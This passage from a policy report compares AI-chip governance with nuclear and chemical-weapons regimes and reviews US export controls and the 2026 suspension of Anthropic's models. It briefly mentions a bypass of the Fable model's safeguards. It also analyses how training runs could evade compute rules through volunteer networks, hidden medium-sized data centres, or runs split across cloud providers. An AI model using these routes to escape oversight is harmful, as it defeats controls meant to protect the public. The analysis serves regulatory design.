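Covenant-72B is the largest by this measure. Each participant trained a full copy of the model for 30 steps and then shared its corrections, compressed more than 146-fold (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026, *Covenant-72B*). The finished model scored 67.1% on a broad test of knowledge, slightly better than the 65.6% scored by Meta's Llama 2 70B, released in 2023. Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*, thought people would have been pleased with it in 2023 or 2024. Leading runs have grown about fivefold a year, so by the end of 2026 Covenant-72B would be closer to 0.01% of the largest run.

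It also provides little information about home computers. *Orion-100B*, a paper by the competitor Macrocosmos, points out that eight B200s cost about $50 an hour to rent, so hardly anyone could take part. Eight B200s also count as 18 H100e, over the draft treaty's limit of 16, so each participant would have had to register.

TAO Daily's *Macrocosmos’ Orion-100B Raises the Ceiling for Decentralized AI Training* calls Orion the largest decentralised run so far. Orion has more parameters than Covenant-72B, but Macrocosmos stopped training it after 1.1 billion tokens, about a thousandth of Covenant-72B's total, so it used roughly 1/700 as much computing power.

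Pluralis-8B is the best evidence on gaming cards. In *Agora*, Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026) got round the memory problem by splitting the model into seven stages, with each card holding only one. The cards compressed the results they passed to the next stage to about a hundredth of the usual size. Cards working on the same stage occasionally averaged a small part of their weights without pausing to wait for one another. The system kept running through 669 arrivals and 607 departures over 40 days. It processed 63% as much text per unit of computing power as a group of H100s in one place, and the model learned almost as well.

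The run was tiny, but its efficiency makes the exemption look less secure. At the same rate per machine, 13,000 similar machines could reach the draft treaty's limit of 10²⁴ operations in 40 days. About 1.3 million, roughly the number of cards gamers buy every ten days, could reach the reporting threshold of 10²⁶ in President Biden's order in the same time. Efficiency would almost certainly fall in a larger network. For a related method, Epoch AI extrapolates that 10,000 participants would need about six times as much computing as a single data centre to get the same result. If that held here, reaching the lower limit would take nearly 80,000 machines.

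Organisers would also have to recruit all those people, and could hardly do so in secret. Epoch AI looked at how much computing power volunteers have pooled in the past. The largest such project was Folding@home, which used idle home computers to simulate proteins. At its peak, it could have done about 2 × 10²⁵ operations in 100 days, enough to train a leading model of the GPT-4 generation. The Bitcoin network, whose members earn money, has about $30 billion of equipment. The same sum would buy an AI site capable of about 3 × 10²⁷ operations.

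Decentralised training runs have grown about 20-fold a year since 2020. If they and the largest runs kept growing at their current rates, the decentralised runs would catch up in five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, because organisers will struggle to gather enough chips, but it expects decentralised runs to stay only moderately behind the largest. Rules about data centres could then restrict only models too large to train this way.

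The more immediate problem may be medium-sized data centres. Google DeepMind (2026) has described a training method that works at ordinary internet speeds and can mix different generations of chips. It ran more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation. Google wants to use spare capacity in its own buildings, but a government could use the same idea to hide a training run. A developer could also divide a run among several cloud companies so that none of them had anything to report, which Ansari compares to money launderers splitting large deposits.

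### What nuclear inspectors leave out

The nuclear system exempts small amounts too. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, which dates from 1971, a country can ask the agency to exempt up to one kilogram of plutonium, or ten tonnes of natural uranium, or twenty tonnes of thorium. For highly enriched uranium the kilogram refers to the uranium-235 inside. Lower grades count for less, by a formula that reduces the weight as enrichment falls:

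counted weight = actual weight × 5 × (share of uranium-235)²

A country could therefore exempt 80 kilograms of reactor fuel enriched to 5%. It can separately exempt gram quantities in measuring instruments.

These limits apply to the whole country at any one time, so ten laboratories can't each exempt a kilogram of plutonium. Everything a country exempts comes to at most an eighth of what the IAEA treats as enough for a bomb. If a country wants to process or store exempted material together with safeguarded material, the agreement requires it to arrange for safeguards to apply to the exempted material again.

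Household goods get even less attention. An ordinary ionisation smoke detector contains about a third of a microgram of americium-241. In the United States the manufacturer needs a licence, but the householder doesn't have to register the detector or report its loss. Americium can in principle sustain a chain reaction, but that would take about 60 kilograms, the amount in 200 billion detectors. In the 1990s a Michigan teenager, David Hahn, collected americium from about a hundred detectors, along with other radioactive goods, and tried to build a reactor in his mother's garden shed. He never came close to a chain reaction, but officials had to clear away the contaminated shed.

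Stronger radioactive sources, such as those in cancer clinics and industrial X-ray equipment, could cause serious harm on their own. An IAEA code of conduct divides sources into five categories and asks countries to keep a national register of at least the top two. The American register covers roughly 80,000 sources, and owners have to report each transfer by the end of the next working day. It would take about 16 million smoke detectors to hold enough americium to reach the second category.

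Owners still lose radioactive sources. By the end of 2024, countries had reported 4,390 incidents of loss, theft and other unauthorised activity to the IAEA's database, 147 of them in that year. Only about 350 had a confirmed or likely link to trafficking or malicious use. Reporting is voluntary, so the true numbers are higher. In 1987 scrap collectors in Goiânia, Brazil, took apart a caesium source from an abandoned clinic, and four people died. The source was strong enough to fall in today's second category. A far weaker capsule, smaller than a coin, fell off a lorry in Western Australia in January 2023. Searchers found it within days along a 1,400-kilometre route by detecting its radiation, which would not work for a lost graphics card.

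The nuclear regime can tolerate losses of weak sources because a thief would need impossibly many to make a weapon. A single gaming card is similarly harmless in most hands, but cards are easier to combine. Someone collecting americium has to extract it from millions of detectors, while the volunteers in the Pluralis run only had to install a program. The dangerous number of cards is also far smaller than 200 billion, and it falls as algorithms improve. The IAEA has not had to change its one-kilogram limit in half a century, but a similar limit for chips might be out of date within a few years.

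The comparison therefore supports exempting a single card in a home, but not 10,000 cards in a warehouse. Governments could copy the rule on pooled nuclear material and withdraw the exemption once a group of cards working together exceeds a certain size. For warehouses, sellers could report bulk orders, with serial numbers, but not ordinary purchases. For volunteer networks, regulating the organiser would make more sense than regulating the people who lend their cards. Pluralis ran a service that checked each machine's software, decided when it could join and assigned it a stage of the model, so a regulator could have contacted one company about that run. A later network might operate without a central company.

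## What private ownership changes

Pluralis is a private company, and so are nearly all the firms that design, make and own AI chips. Klyman and Piliero, among others, argue that this weakens the comparison with nuclear technology. American history offers a test of their argument. The government once owned almost all of the country's nuclear industry, then spent half a century letting private owners into the civilian part, and it kept control despite some trouble from them.

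### From a government monopoly to private uranium

Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, the civilian Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) owned all the fissile material in the United States and nearly every plant that could make it. Companies still did much of the work. Union Carbide, a chemicals firm, ran the enrichment plants at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, but owned neither the machines nor the uranium.

In 1954 Congress let companies own reactors under licence from the Atomic Energy Commission. The commission kept ownership of the fuel, according to the encyclopedia entry *Atomic Energy Act 68 Stat 919 (1954)*. Utilities leased enriched uranium from it, returned what was left and paid for what they had burned or lost.

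The leasing system began to end in August 1964, when President Lyndon Johnson signed a law that allowed private ownership of reactor fuel "for the first time", as he said in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials* (1964). By the middle of 1973 utilities had to own their fuel. Congress kept privately owned fuel under government control. According to the legal notes on CustomsMobile, a website that reprints American statutes, the 1964 law extended the stated aim of government control to material "whether owned by the Government or others" and added the aim of ensuring that the government could enforce agreements with other countries.

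Government ownership had not protected nuclear material very well. In 1965 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) found that more than 90 kilograms of highly enriched uranium, enough for about three bombs, was missing from a private fuel factory in Apollo, Pennsylvania. Most of it belonged to the government. The AEC had relied largely on making companies pay for losses, assuming they would be careful with something so expensive. The factory's owner paid, but investigators never established whether the uranium had ended up in pipes and waste or somebody had taken it.

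Over the next few years the AEC wrote much stricter rules on measuring, recording and guarding nuclear material. Lyall Johnson, an AEC official, had already pointed out in *AEC Regulation of Privately Owned Special Nuclear Material* (1966) that the new law changed how the commission regulated as well as who owned the fuel. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over this work in 1975. It can fine a licence holder more than $300,000 a day for each violation, or shut the plant.

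Reactor owners also face liability. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, each large plant must carry private insurance, now $500 million. If a serious accident costs more than that, all reactor owners share the excess, up to a total of about $16 billion. Insurers therefore send their own engineers to inspect plants, and every utility has a reason to care how the others run their reactors. AI companies don't share liability in this way. But nuclear insurance covers accidents, so it does little to stop someone diverting uranium to a weapon.

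In July 1998 the US government sold its enrichment business, the United States Enrichment Corporation (USEC), for about $1.9 billion. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) continued to supervise the plants, and the law barred foreigners from controlling the company.

Privatizing USEC created a conflict of interest. The company was also the government's agent for buying uranium that Russia had taken from dismantled warheads and diluted to reactor grade. Buying more of it was better for American security, but the imports competed with USEC's own output. In 1999, when prices were low, the company threatened to give up the role unless the government covered some of its losses, then backed down. The purchases continued until 2013. Nvidia would be in a similar position if a government relied on it to keep chips away from customers who wanted to buy them.

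USEC went bankrupt in 2014 and became Centrus. It now has private rivals, including General Matter, a start-up backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, which plans a plant in Kentucky. General Matter needs an NRC licence before it can enrich uranium there, as its investors knew when they invested. They can also expect public help, since in January 2026 the Department of Energy awarded General Matter, Centrus and Orano up to $900 million each.

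### A company under a treaty

Germany, the Netherlands and Britain jointly control Urenco, a partly private company. They signed the Treaty of Almelo in 1970, before the company existed. Urenco's *Annual Report 2022* says that the treaty sets the principles for supervising its technology and enrichment work. A Joint Committee of officials from the three governments decides on safeguards, secrecy and exports of the technology, and its decisions must be unanimous.

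Urenco's German shareholders, E.ON and RWE, therefore share in the profits but have no right to take centrifuge designs elsewhere. When the Dutch government agreed in 2013 to sell its one-third stake, it attached conditions on non-proliferation, safety and security of supply, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013). The treaty would still have applied to any buyer, but none of the shareholders ended up selling.

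The British government's request that Urenco support its military enrichment program is the latest test of the treaty. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* (2026) finds that Britain's partners have no legal power under the treaty to stop it from building a dedicated military enrichment plant. A later treaty, which brought in France, restricts only commercial use of the shared centrifuge technology outside the partnership. Urenco, which has two private shareholders, could therefore help enrich uranium for military use at the request of one of its government shareholders.

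Private ownership alone doesn't prevent government control. Licensing and material accounting rules apply to a nuclear fuel plant whoever owns it, and a treaty can bind owners in several countries. It is harder to say whether governments could impose the same obligations on chip companies that have grown very large without them.

### Where chip companies differ

Nuclear companies entered an industry that the government had built and could keep closed. The AEC could set its conditions before deciding who got a licence. Chip designers and cloud companies already have factories, customers and shareholders, and a new licence would have to apply to millions of chips that they have already sold or installed. Governments often regulate existing industries, but they have less bargaining power when they offer nothing in return.

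Jurisdiction is also more complicated for chips than for nuclear plants. A nuclear licence belongs to a plant at a fixed address, while an AI chip may have an American designer, a Taiwanese manufacturer, Korean memory and a Malaysian owner who rents it to a customer in another country. The American government can regulate much of this chain because its export rules cover many foreign-made chips that depend on American technology, but other governments can resist. In September 2025 the Dutch government issued an order giving it power over major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips in the Netherlands. China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories, carmakers began to run short of parts, and the Dutch suspended the order in November. Urenco avoided this kind of dispute because the governments behind it agreed on the rules before the company was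 formed.

The manager of an enrichment plant knows what is in the centrifuges, but a cloud company often doesn't know what its customers are computing, and may have promised not to look in order to protect their trade secrets. Nvidia's H100 has a "confidential computing" mode, which encrypts a customer's data so that the owner of the machine can't read it. A regulator could learn where the chips are by licensing their owners, but the customers would need legal duties as well. In January 2024 the Biden administration proposed that American cloud companies verify their foreign customers and report those training large models, but it left office without finishing the rule. Customer lists are also sensitive, and Nvidia identifies some of its largest buyers in its accounts only by letters, such as "Customer A".

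Finally, governments paid for much of the nuclear industry but pay for hardly any AI computing. The AEC built the enrichment plants, leased out the fuel and could refuse to supply a company that broke its rules. The companies that own AI chips have raised their money from customers and investors, and by Thompson's argument they need to sell to everyone to keep raising it. A regulator can still threaten them with fines or closure, but not with the loss of a subsidy, because they don't receive one.

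### Inspecting private chemical plants

The chemical industry was also large and mostly private before international inspectors arrived. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, covers the plants of companies that make pesticides, dyes, plastics and medicines. Countries pass laws that require these companies to cooperate. Britain did so with its Chemical Weapons Act of 1996, according to UK government guidance.

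Companies report to their governments, which send yearly declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. The declarations cover roughly 5,000 plant sites, and inspectors visit a selection. The convention sorts chemicals into three schedules, from those with almost no peaceful use to those that industry makes in large amounts. Most inspections are of plants that make none of the listed chemicals but might be able to, as these figures for 2024 from the annual report of the OPCW (2025) indicate:

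| Type of plant | Inspections | Inspector-days | Days per inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: little or no peaceful use | 11 | 229 | 21 |
| Schedule 2: some legitimate uses | 42 | 755 | 18 |
| Schedule 3: made in large commercial amounts | 10 | 98 | 10 |
| Other chemical production | 137 | 1,141 | 8 |
| Total | 200 | 2,223 | 11 |

OPCW member states have approved 210 industry inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027, which would bring the number back to its usual level before the pandemic. Inspectors have carried out 4,891 industry inspections in more than 80 countries since 1997, according to OPCW's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling and Use* (2025). Companies have evidently come to accept inspectors in their plants, and the treaty's confidentiality rules limit what inspectors may ask for and pass on. The American government protected its companies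 further by forbidding inspectors to take samples out of the country for analysis.

This shows that inspectors can enter an established private industry, but their visits could be rare. At 200 inspections a year, the average site would wait about 25 years for a visit. If a chip agency made the same number of visits to 2,000 large data centres, each would wait ten years, by which time many owners would have replaced all their chips twice. Chemical inspectors can accept long gaps partly because other plants are much less suited to making weapons than those covered by the first two schedules, whereas a large data centre can switch to a forbidden training run without changing any equipment.

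Some governments also file their declarations late. Of the 90 countries that had activities to declare for 2024, 21 missed the deadline, according to OPCW's *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025* (2026). Governments might find it even harder to deliver the draft superintelligence treaty's 90-day updates on time.

The convention has a stronger tool for suspected cheating. Any member can demand a short-notice "challenge inspection" in any other, and it goes ahead unless three-quarters of the OPCW's Executive Council vote to stop it. Under the draft superintelligence treaty, the United States or China could block a special inspection alone. But no country has ever requested a challenge inspection, even though the OPCW found that Syria's armed forces had used chemical weapons after Syria joined. The Syrian government owned the weapons programme and was itself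 deceiving the inspectors.

### Governments as shareholders

Governments have begun to buy into the chip industry. In August 2025 the American government agreed to take nearly 10% of Intel for $8.9 billion, most of it grants that Congress had already provided for chip factories. Fortune (2025) reported that the government would have no board seat and no role in running the company. It will also vote with Intel's board on most matters, according to BetaNews. If Intel's stake in its factory business falls below 51%, the government can buy another 5% of Intel at $20 a share.

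That option could discourage Intel from selling its factories, but it gives officials no say over who buys the chips. The deal removed some public control, because the government gave up its right to reclaim part of the earlier grants or share in the profits. Intel makes few of the world's AI chips, so even with a much larger stake, officials could not have used it to learn where most of those chips went.

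The American government now has a more direct interest in Nvidia's sales. In December 2025 President Trump said that the government would take 25% of the revenue from H200 chips sold to China. This is a strange position for a regulator, because it would earn more by approving more exports.

China's state has put in much more money. Its main chip investment fund raised 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion, for a third round in 2024, and state-owned companies are the largest shareholders in SMIC. Officials also use their influence as customers. According to Reuters, in 2025 they told state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and some still under construction had to remove foreign ones.

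The rights attached to a government's stake in a company can matter more than its size. A Chinese state body took 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and received one of its three board seats, while the American government's 10% stake in Intel includes no board seat. China's position is therefore closer to control, but the smuggled Nvidia chips in Chinese universities suggest that officials either don't know where all the hardware is or tolerate the smuggling.

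### The order to Anthropic

The American government took its most forceful action against a company in which it had no stake. On 12 June 2026, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department suspending access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and on Anthropic's own staff. The company could not check every user's nationality in real time, as Cody explains in *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026), so it shut the models down for everyone.

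In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said the government seemed worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. Anthropic had seen this method used to find a few minor software flaws, which it said other public models could also find. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a process set out in law.

The legal basis was doubtful. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* describes the letter as an "is informed" notice, which lets the department confidentially tell one company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. But Fable's users receive only its answers and never see the model's weights, and the department had said in 2016 that potential access to a technology did not by itself count as receiving it. The department might reply that foreign companies can copy a model's abilities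 by collecting enough of its answers, a method called distillation. The essay finds this unconvincing because the rules exempt some releases of ordinary software that a skilled engineer could take apart. A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had agreed to more safeguards and before a court had settled the question. The law firm Spencer Fane notes that the department kept the right to reimpose them but did not define what would justify doing so. The commitments apply only to Anthropic, but other companies noticed. On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and received permission for a broad launch in July.

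The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps amount to licensing, although the president's executive order of 2 June disclaimed licensing. The government completed a "voluntary framework" for advanced models in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that outsiders still could not tell which models the framework covered or whether companies could share those models with other governments.

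For eighteen days, the order gave the government real control over two products, which is more than its shares in Intel have given it over any. The IAEA has no comparable power to stop a plant from operating. But so far the order is an emergency measure rather than a system of control. An NRC licence holder knows the conditions in advance, can ask for a hearing and has to keep accounts that inspectors check. The Commerce Department had no such accounts from Anthropic and did not ask where the company's chips were. Anthropic kept the weights, could use the same chips for its other models that evening and could still train its next model.

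The same kind of letter has a firmer basis when the product is a chip. Tech Policy Press points out that export controls are designed for things that move from one country to another, as chips do and hosted models don't. The Commerce Department used such letters to restrict Nvidia's A100 and H100 in 2022 and the H20 in April 2025, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of H20 stock and orders as a result. But export law doesn't require an American company to register or explain the chips it buys and runs at home, and most of the world's AI compute goes to the United States. Congress would have to pass a law to license the owners of those chips, as it did for reactor owners in 1954.

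## Political will when the industry is this large

A law that licensed the owners of AI chips would put new duties on some of the richest companies in the world.

### The money at stake

Nuclear fuel is a small business by comparison. Reactors need about 50 million SWU of enrichment a year, and utilities pay roughly $100 to $200 for each, depending on when they signed their contracts. With uranium, conversion and fabrication added, the world's reactor fuel costs perhaps $20–30 billion a year:

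| Business | Approximate value per year |
|---|---|
| Uranium enrichment worldwide | $5–10 billion |
| All reactor fuel, including enrichment | $20–30 billion |
| Nvidia's data-centre sales, year to January 2026 | $194 billion |
| Planned 2026 capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | up to $740 billion |

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The four had spent about $410 billion in 2025. Some of the money goes on buildings, power and warehouses, and some goes abroad, but the total equals more than 2% of American GDP. A rule that stopped this spending would probably slow the whole economy.

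But fuel sales understate the revenue that nuclear controls could put at risk. Nuclear power stations generate around 2,700 terawatt-hours a year, worth about $190 billion at $70 per megawatt-hour, which is close to Nvidia's data-centre revenue. Governments accepted safeguards on this industry partly because inspections hardly interrupt it. Reactors keep running while the IAEA counts the fuel. A chip registry would cost owners little for the same reason, whereas limits on sales or training would cost them a great deal.

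American governments have so far restricted sales in only a small part of the market. China, including Hong Kong, accounted for about $17 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the year to January 2025, or 13% of the total. Nvidia now tells investors to expect no revenue from China (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*), although it still sold $2.4 billion of less advanced chips there in its latest quarter. The company has kept growing very fast despite the loss, so the export controls are weak evidence of what governments would do if a rule threatened most of its sales.

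### American chip policy from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the Biden administration began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China. Nvidia redesigned its products to stay within the limits, as the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) recounts. Its A800 and H800 exchanged data with other chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, and the Chinese company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Officials closed this loophole in late 2023 by rating chips by total processing performance. Nvidia then released the H20. In 2024 officials also restricted high-bandwidth memory, which is now the hardest part for Huawei to get.

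The Biden administration published the widest controls, the AI Diffusion Rule, on 15 January 2025, five days before President Biden left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close partners could buy chips without a licence. Most other countries could buy them for approved data centres, up to a limit on total computing power. China, Russia and North Korea could expect to be refused. The rule was also meant to stop Chinese companies from renting restricted chips in other countries. In May, days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would drop the rule.

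The new administration also reversed itself on the H20. It began requiring a licence in April 2025, then approved sales in August in exchange for the government receiving 15% of the proceeds. AMD got the same terms for its MI308. Chinese officials responded by questioning the H20's security and effectively barred another chip Nvidia had designed for China. Trade talks explain some of these changes. The Commerce Department reportedly held back controls during tariff negotiations, and in July it dropped licence requirements for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare-earth magnets for American firms.

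In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the H200, a much stronger chip, to China in return for a 25% share. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) explains that the chips go from Taiwan to an American laboratory for testing before they go to China, and the government collects the 25% as an import tariff when they enter the United States. This may be illegal, since export-control law forbids fees in connection with licences and the Constitution forbids taxes on exports. But it isn't clear who could sue. The companies that pay have little reason to, because the government could respond to losing by refusing them licences.

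Two months after the decision, Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). But by 11 May 2026, the Commerce Department had approved 879,868 H200s and comparable AMD chips for companies with Chinese ties, out of more than 3.4 million requested, according to House committee figures reported in ABC News' *Treasury secretary says no further restrictions needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026). The approvals included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba, both of which the Pentagon has linked to the Chinese military.

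An H200 does arithmetic as fast as an H100, so the approvals came to at least 880,000 H100-equivalents. Chinese companies owned a little over a million at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. If the sellers had delivered every approved chip, that stock would have grown by more than three-quarters, but they did not. Nvidia describes its shipments as "limited".

Policy tightened again in November 2026. Huang briefly resigned over his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American officials are investigating for possible diversion of chips to China. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule on remote access. Overseas data centres that serve companies in countries such as China, Russia, Iran and Cuba must now identify their end users (Tang, 2026, *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*). The rule also adds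 licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It partly overlaps with the diffusion rule, which the administration had dropped eighteen months earlier.

Nvidia said the same week that it had stopped shipping H200s to China, although it had licences to do so. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent then said no further restrictions were necessary.

### What each side wants

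Supporters of the controls mainly fear that China's armed forces will use American chips. Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that if the United States exports advanced chips, it needs confidence that the Chinese military won't get them (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). Supporters also want to preserve the American lead in AI and think that each chip sold to China shortens it.

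Opponents reply that the United States gains more if other countries build on its products. Huang listed this first among the principles in his written evidence to the Senate, followed by the principle that Americans should get the best chips first and in the largest numbers (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). The Bureau of Industry and Security justified the H200 decision in similar terms. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, argued that controlled sales would strengthen American technology. Many opponents also argue that a ban pushes China to develop its own chips. China's government objects to the controls as a threat to global supply chains.

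The two sides disagree most about whether Chinese companies would stay dependent on Nvidia if they could buy from it. The events of 2025 weaken Nvidia's argument that they would. China's government discouraged purchases of the H20 just after the United States had allowed them, and it has pursued self-sufficiency in chips since 2014, long before the first controls on AI chips. Sales might delay that effort a little, but China would hardly abandon it. Meanwhile, the chips would give Chinese developers the computing power that Huawei can't yet supply.

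### Three bills in Congress

The Chip Security Act would do the most to account for individual chips. It would give the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification for advanced chips before export, and 17 Republicans and 13 Democrats back it, according to Legis1. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it 42 to 0 in March 2026. But the bill's wording leaves room for weak enforcement. Newsroom America lists facility inspections, signals from the chips and companies' own statements as ways to comply, and the statements would be the easiest to falsify.

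The AI Overwatch Act would stop sales of Nvidia's Blackwell generation to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would also give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. The House version passed committee 42 to 2 in January despite White House opposition (Roll Call, *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs*, 2026). The third bill, the MATCH Act, would restrict the chipmaking equipment that ASML and Tokyo Electron can sell to China and give allied governments 150 days to adopt matching rules. Negotiators have already softened it to let ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

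Senators added the three measures to the annual defence bill in July, and China's government denounced them (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed them for the first time, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal describes Scott's approval as the last that congressional leaders needed. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the measures will probably become law, but as of 4 December it had not voted on the final text.

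Nvidia's objections have changed. In August 2025 its chief security officer wrote that building remote controls into chips would create weaknesses hackers could exploit and damage trust in American technology. His concern about trust had some basis, because Chinese officials were then questioning Nvidia about supposed tracking features in the H20. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the Chip Security Act's requirements "new" and "untested". Nvidia now requires some foreign customers to use its own tracking software, and Huang told the Senate that no company can stop smuggling without the government's help.

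Nvidia was still working against the bills in September. *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026) reports that the two companies were asking the White House to remove or weaken the chip provisions. The year before, Nvidia had persuaded Congress to drop a similar measure, the GAIN AI Act, with White House support. At the December hearing, Senator Jim Banks, who sponsors the AI Overwatch Act, told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked him why he now claimed to support it.

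Companies disclose their total lobbying spending, not the amount for each bill, so $5 million is probably everything Nvidia spent on lobbying in a year. It had disclosed $640,000 for 2024. Its data-centre business takes in $5 million every 15 minutes. Companies that sell location technology also lobby. NBC reported that three of them had urged Congress to pass the Chip Security Act and had acknowledged that they would profit from it, according to a summary by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026).

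### Enforcement and its results

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the export rules on a small budget. Congress gave it $191 million for 2025 and about $235 million for 2026 to cover every kind of dual-use product. The IAEA spends a broadly similar amount on safeguards, but safeguards are its inspectors' only job. BIS had about a dozen export control officers abroad in 2025, and one of them covered most of South-East Asia.

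The government could easily afford to spend more. At about $30,000 a chip, a 25% charge on every chip BIS had approved by May would have raised over $6 billion, more than 25 times BIS's budget.

Penalties are also low. *The Semiconductor Industry and Regulatory Compliance*, a 2025 essay by the security expert Schneier and two co-authors, compares chip companies with banks. Large banks employ thousands of compliance staff because they expect enormous fines if they fail to comply. The American securities regulator imposed $6.4 billion of penalties in 2022. BIS fined Cadence $95 million for illegally selling chip-design technology to China. Nvidia has recently appointed a chief compliance officer and set up a board committee on export controls, but only during the scandal, after four years of controls.

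Estimates of how many chips reached China unlawfully vary widely. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research group, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand arrived in 2024, with a median of 140,000. Tavenner's figure of more than 450,000 chips and Epoch AI's median of 660,000 H100-equivalents are higher, but they cover longer periods. In one American case from March 2026, prosecutors put the value of the servers and other technology involved at $2.5 billion.

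By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers brought less computing power into China over several years than American officials approved for sale there in the first few months of 2026. Better tracking would have exposed the smuggling but would not have affected the licensed sales.

### Signs that governments will act

Governments have still imposed costs on this industry. Three successive American administrations have restricted chip sales to China, over the objections of the companies that lost those sales. The restrictions on the H20 cost Nvidia billions of dollars. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that House members questioned Huang in private for more than 11 hours in December, two days before his Senate hearing. Scott said at the hearing that anyone looking for bipartisanship had found it (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO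 Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

The small number of buyers also helps. A fuel tax raises costs for nearly every voter, but a register of large clusters would directly affect only a few hundred companies, with most of the work falling on five. The industry also doesn't always lobby as a group. Amazon and Microsoft supported the GAIN AI Act in 2025 while Nvidia fought it, because the bill would have given American customers priority over Chinese ones.

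Polls show that many people are worried about AI. The Pew Research Center found in June 2025 that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37% in 2021. Only 10% were more excited than concerned. In a Gallup survey that spring, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI developed more slowly as a result. However, respondents did not have to give anything up to support slower development. Pew and Gallup did not ask in these polls whether people would accept lower share prices or the loss of a service they use. Voters can also favour regulation without choosing a candidate because of it.

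Nearly all of this agreement concerns China. The three bills and the remote-access rule apply to chips or equipment abroad, and none of them would make an American company register what it runs at home. At the hearing, Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, promised to fight for limits on AI development in the next Congress, then said that whatever Americans thought about regulation, she had not met one who wanted the Chinese military to use American AI. Support for keeping chips from a rival doesn't imply support for supervising American companies, and a treaty would need both governments to accept supervision.

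### The crises behind nuclear control

Nuclear controls also gained most of their support after shocks:

| Shock | Response | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Hiroshima and Nagasaki, August 1945 | Congress puts the American nuclear industry under government ownership, August 1946 | 1 year |
| India's first nuclear test, May 1974 | Exporting countries publish shared rules for nuclear sales, 1978 | 4 years |
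| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | Exporters agree to control dual-use goods, 1992 | 1 year |
| Discovery of Iraq's secret programme, 1991 | The IAEA's board approves the additional protocol, 1997 | 6 years |

India's test particularly embarrassed the exporters because the plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, with heavy water from the United States. The main suppliers began meeting in London the following year and became the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

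Supplier countries kept competing for orders. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors, along with enrichment and reprocessing technology, and went ahead despite American protests. France agreed to build reprocessing plants for South Korea and Pakistan, and gave up both projects only after heavy American pressure. The United States had itself helped its European rivals in 1974, when the Atomic Energy Commission stopped accepting new enrichment orders because its plants were fully booked and foreign utilities looked to Europe for fuel. Huang predicts that Chinese customers who can't buy from Nvidia will likewise turn to its rivals.

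For years West Germany and France also refused to require buyers to accept IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. The suppliers agreed on that rule only in 1992, eighteen years after India's test. By then few countries were ordering reactors, so exporters had less to lose. Chip companies, by contrast, have more to lose each year, as their sales have been growing faster than governments' willingness to restrict them.

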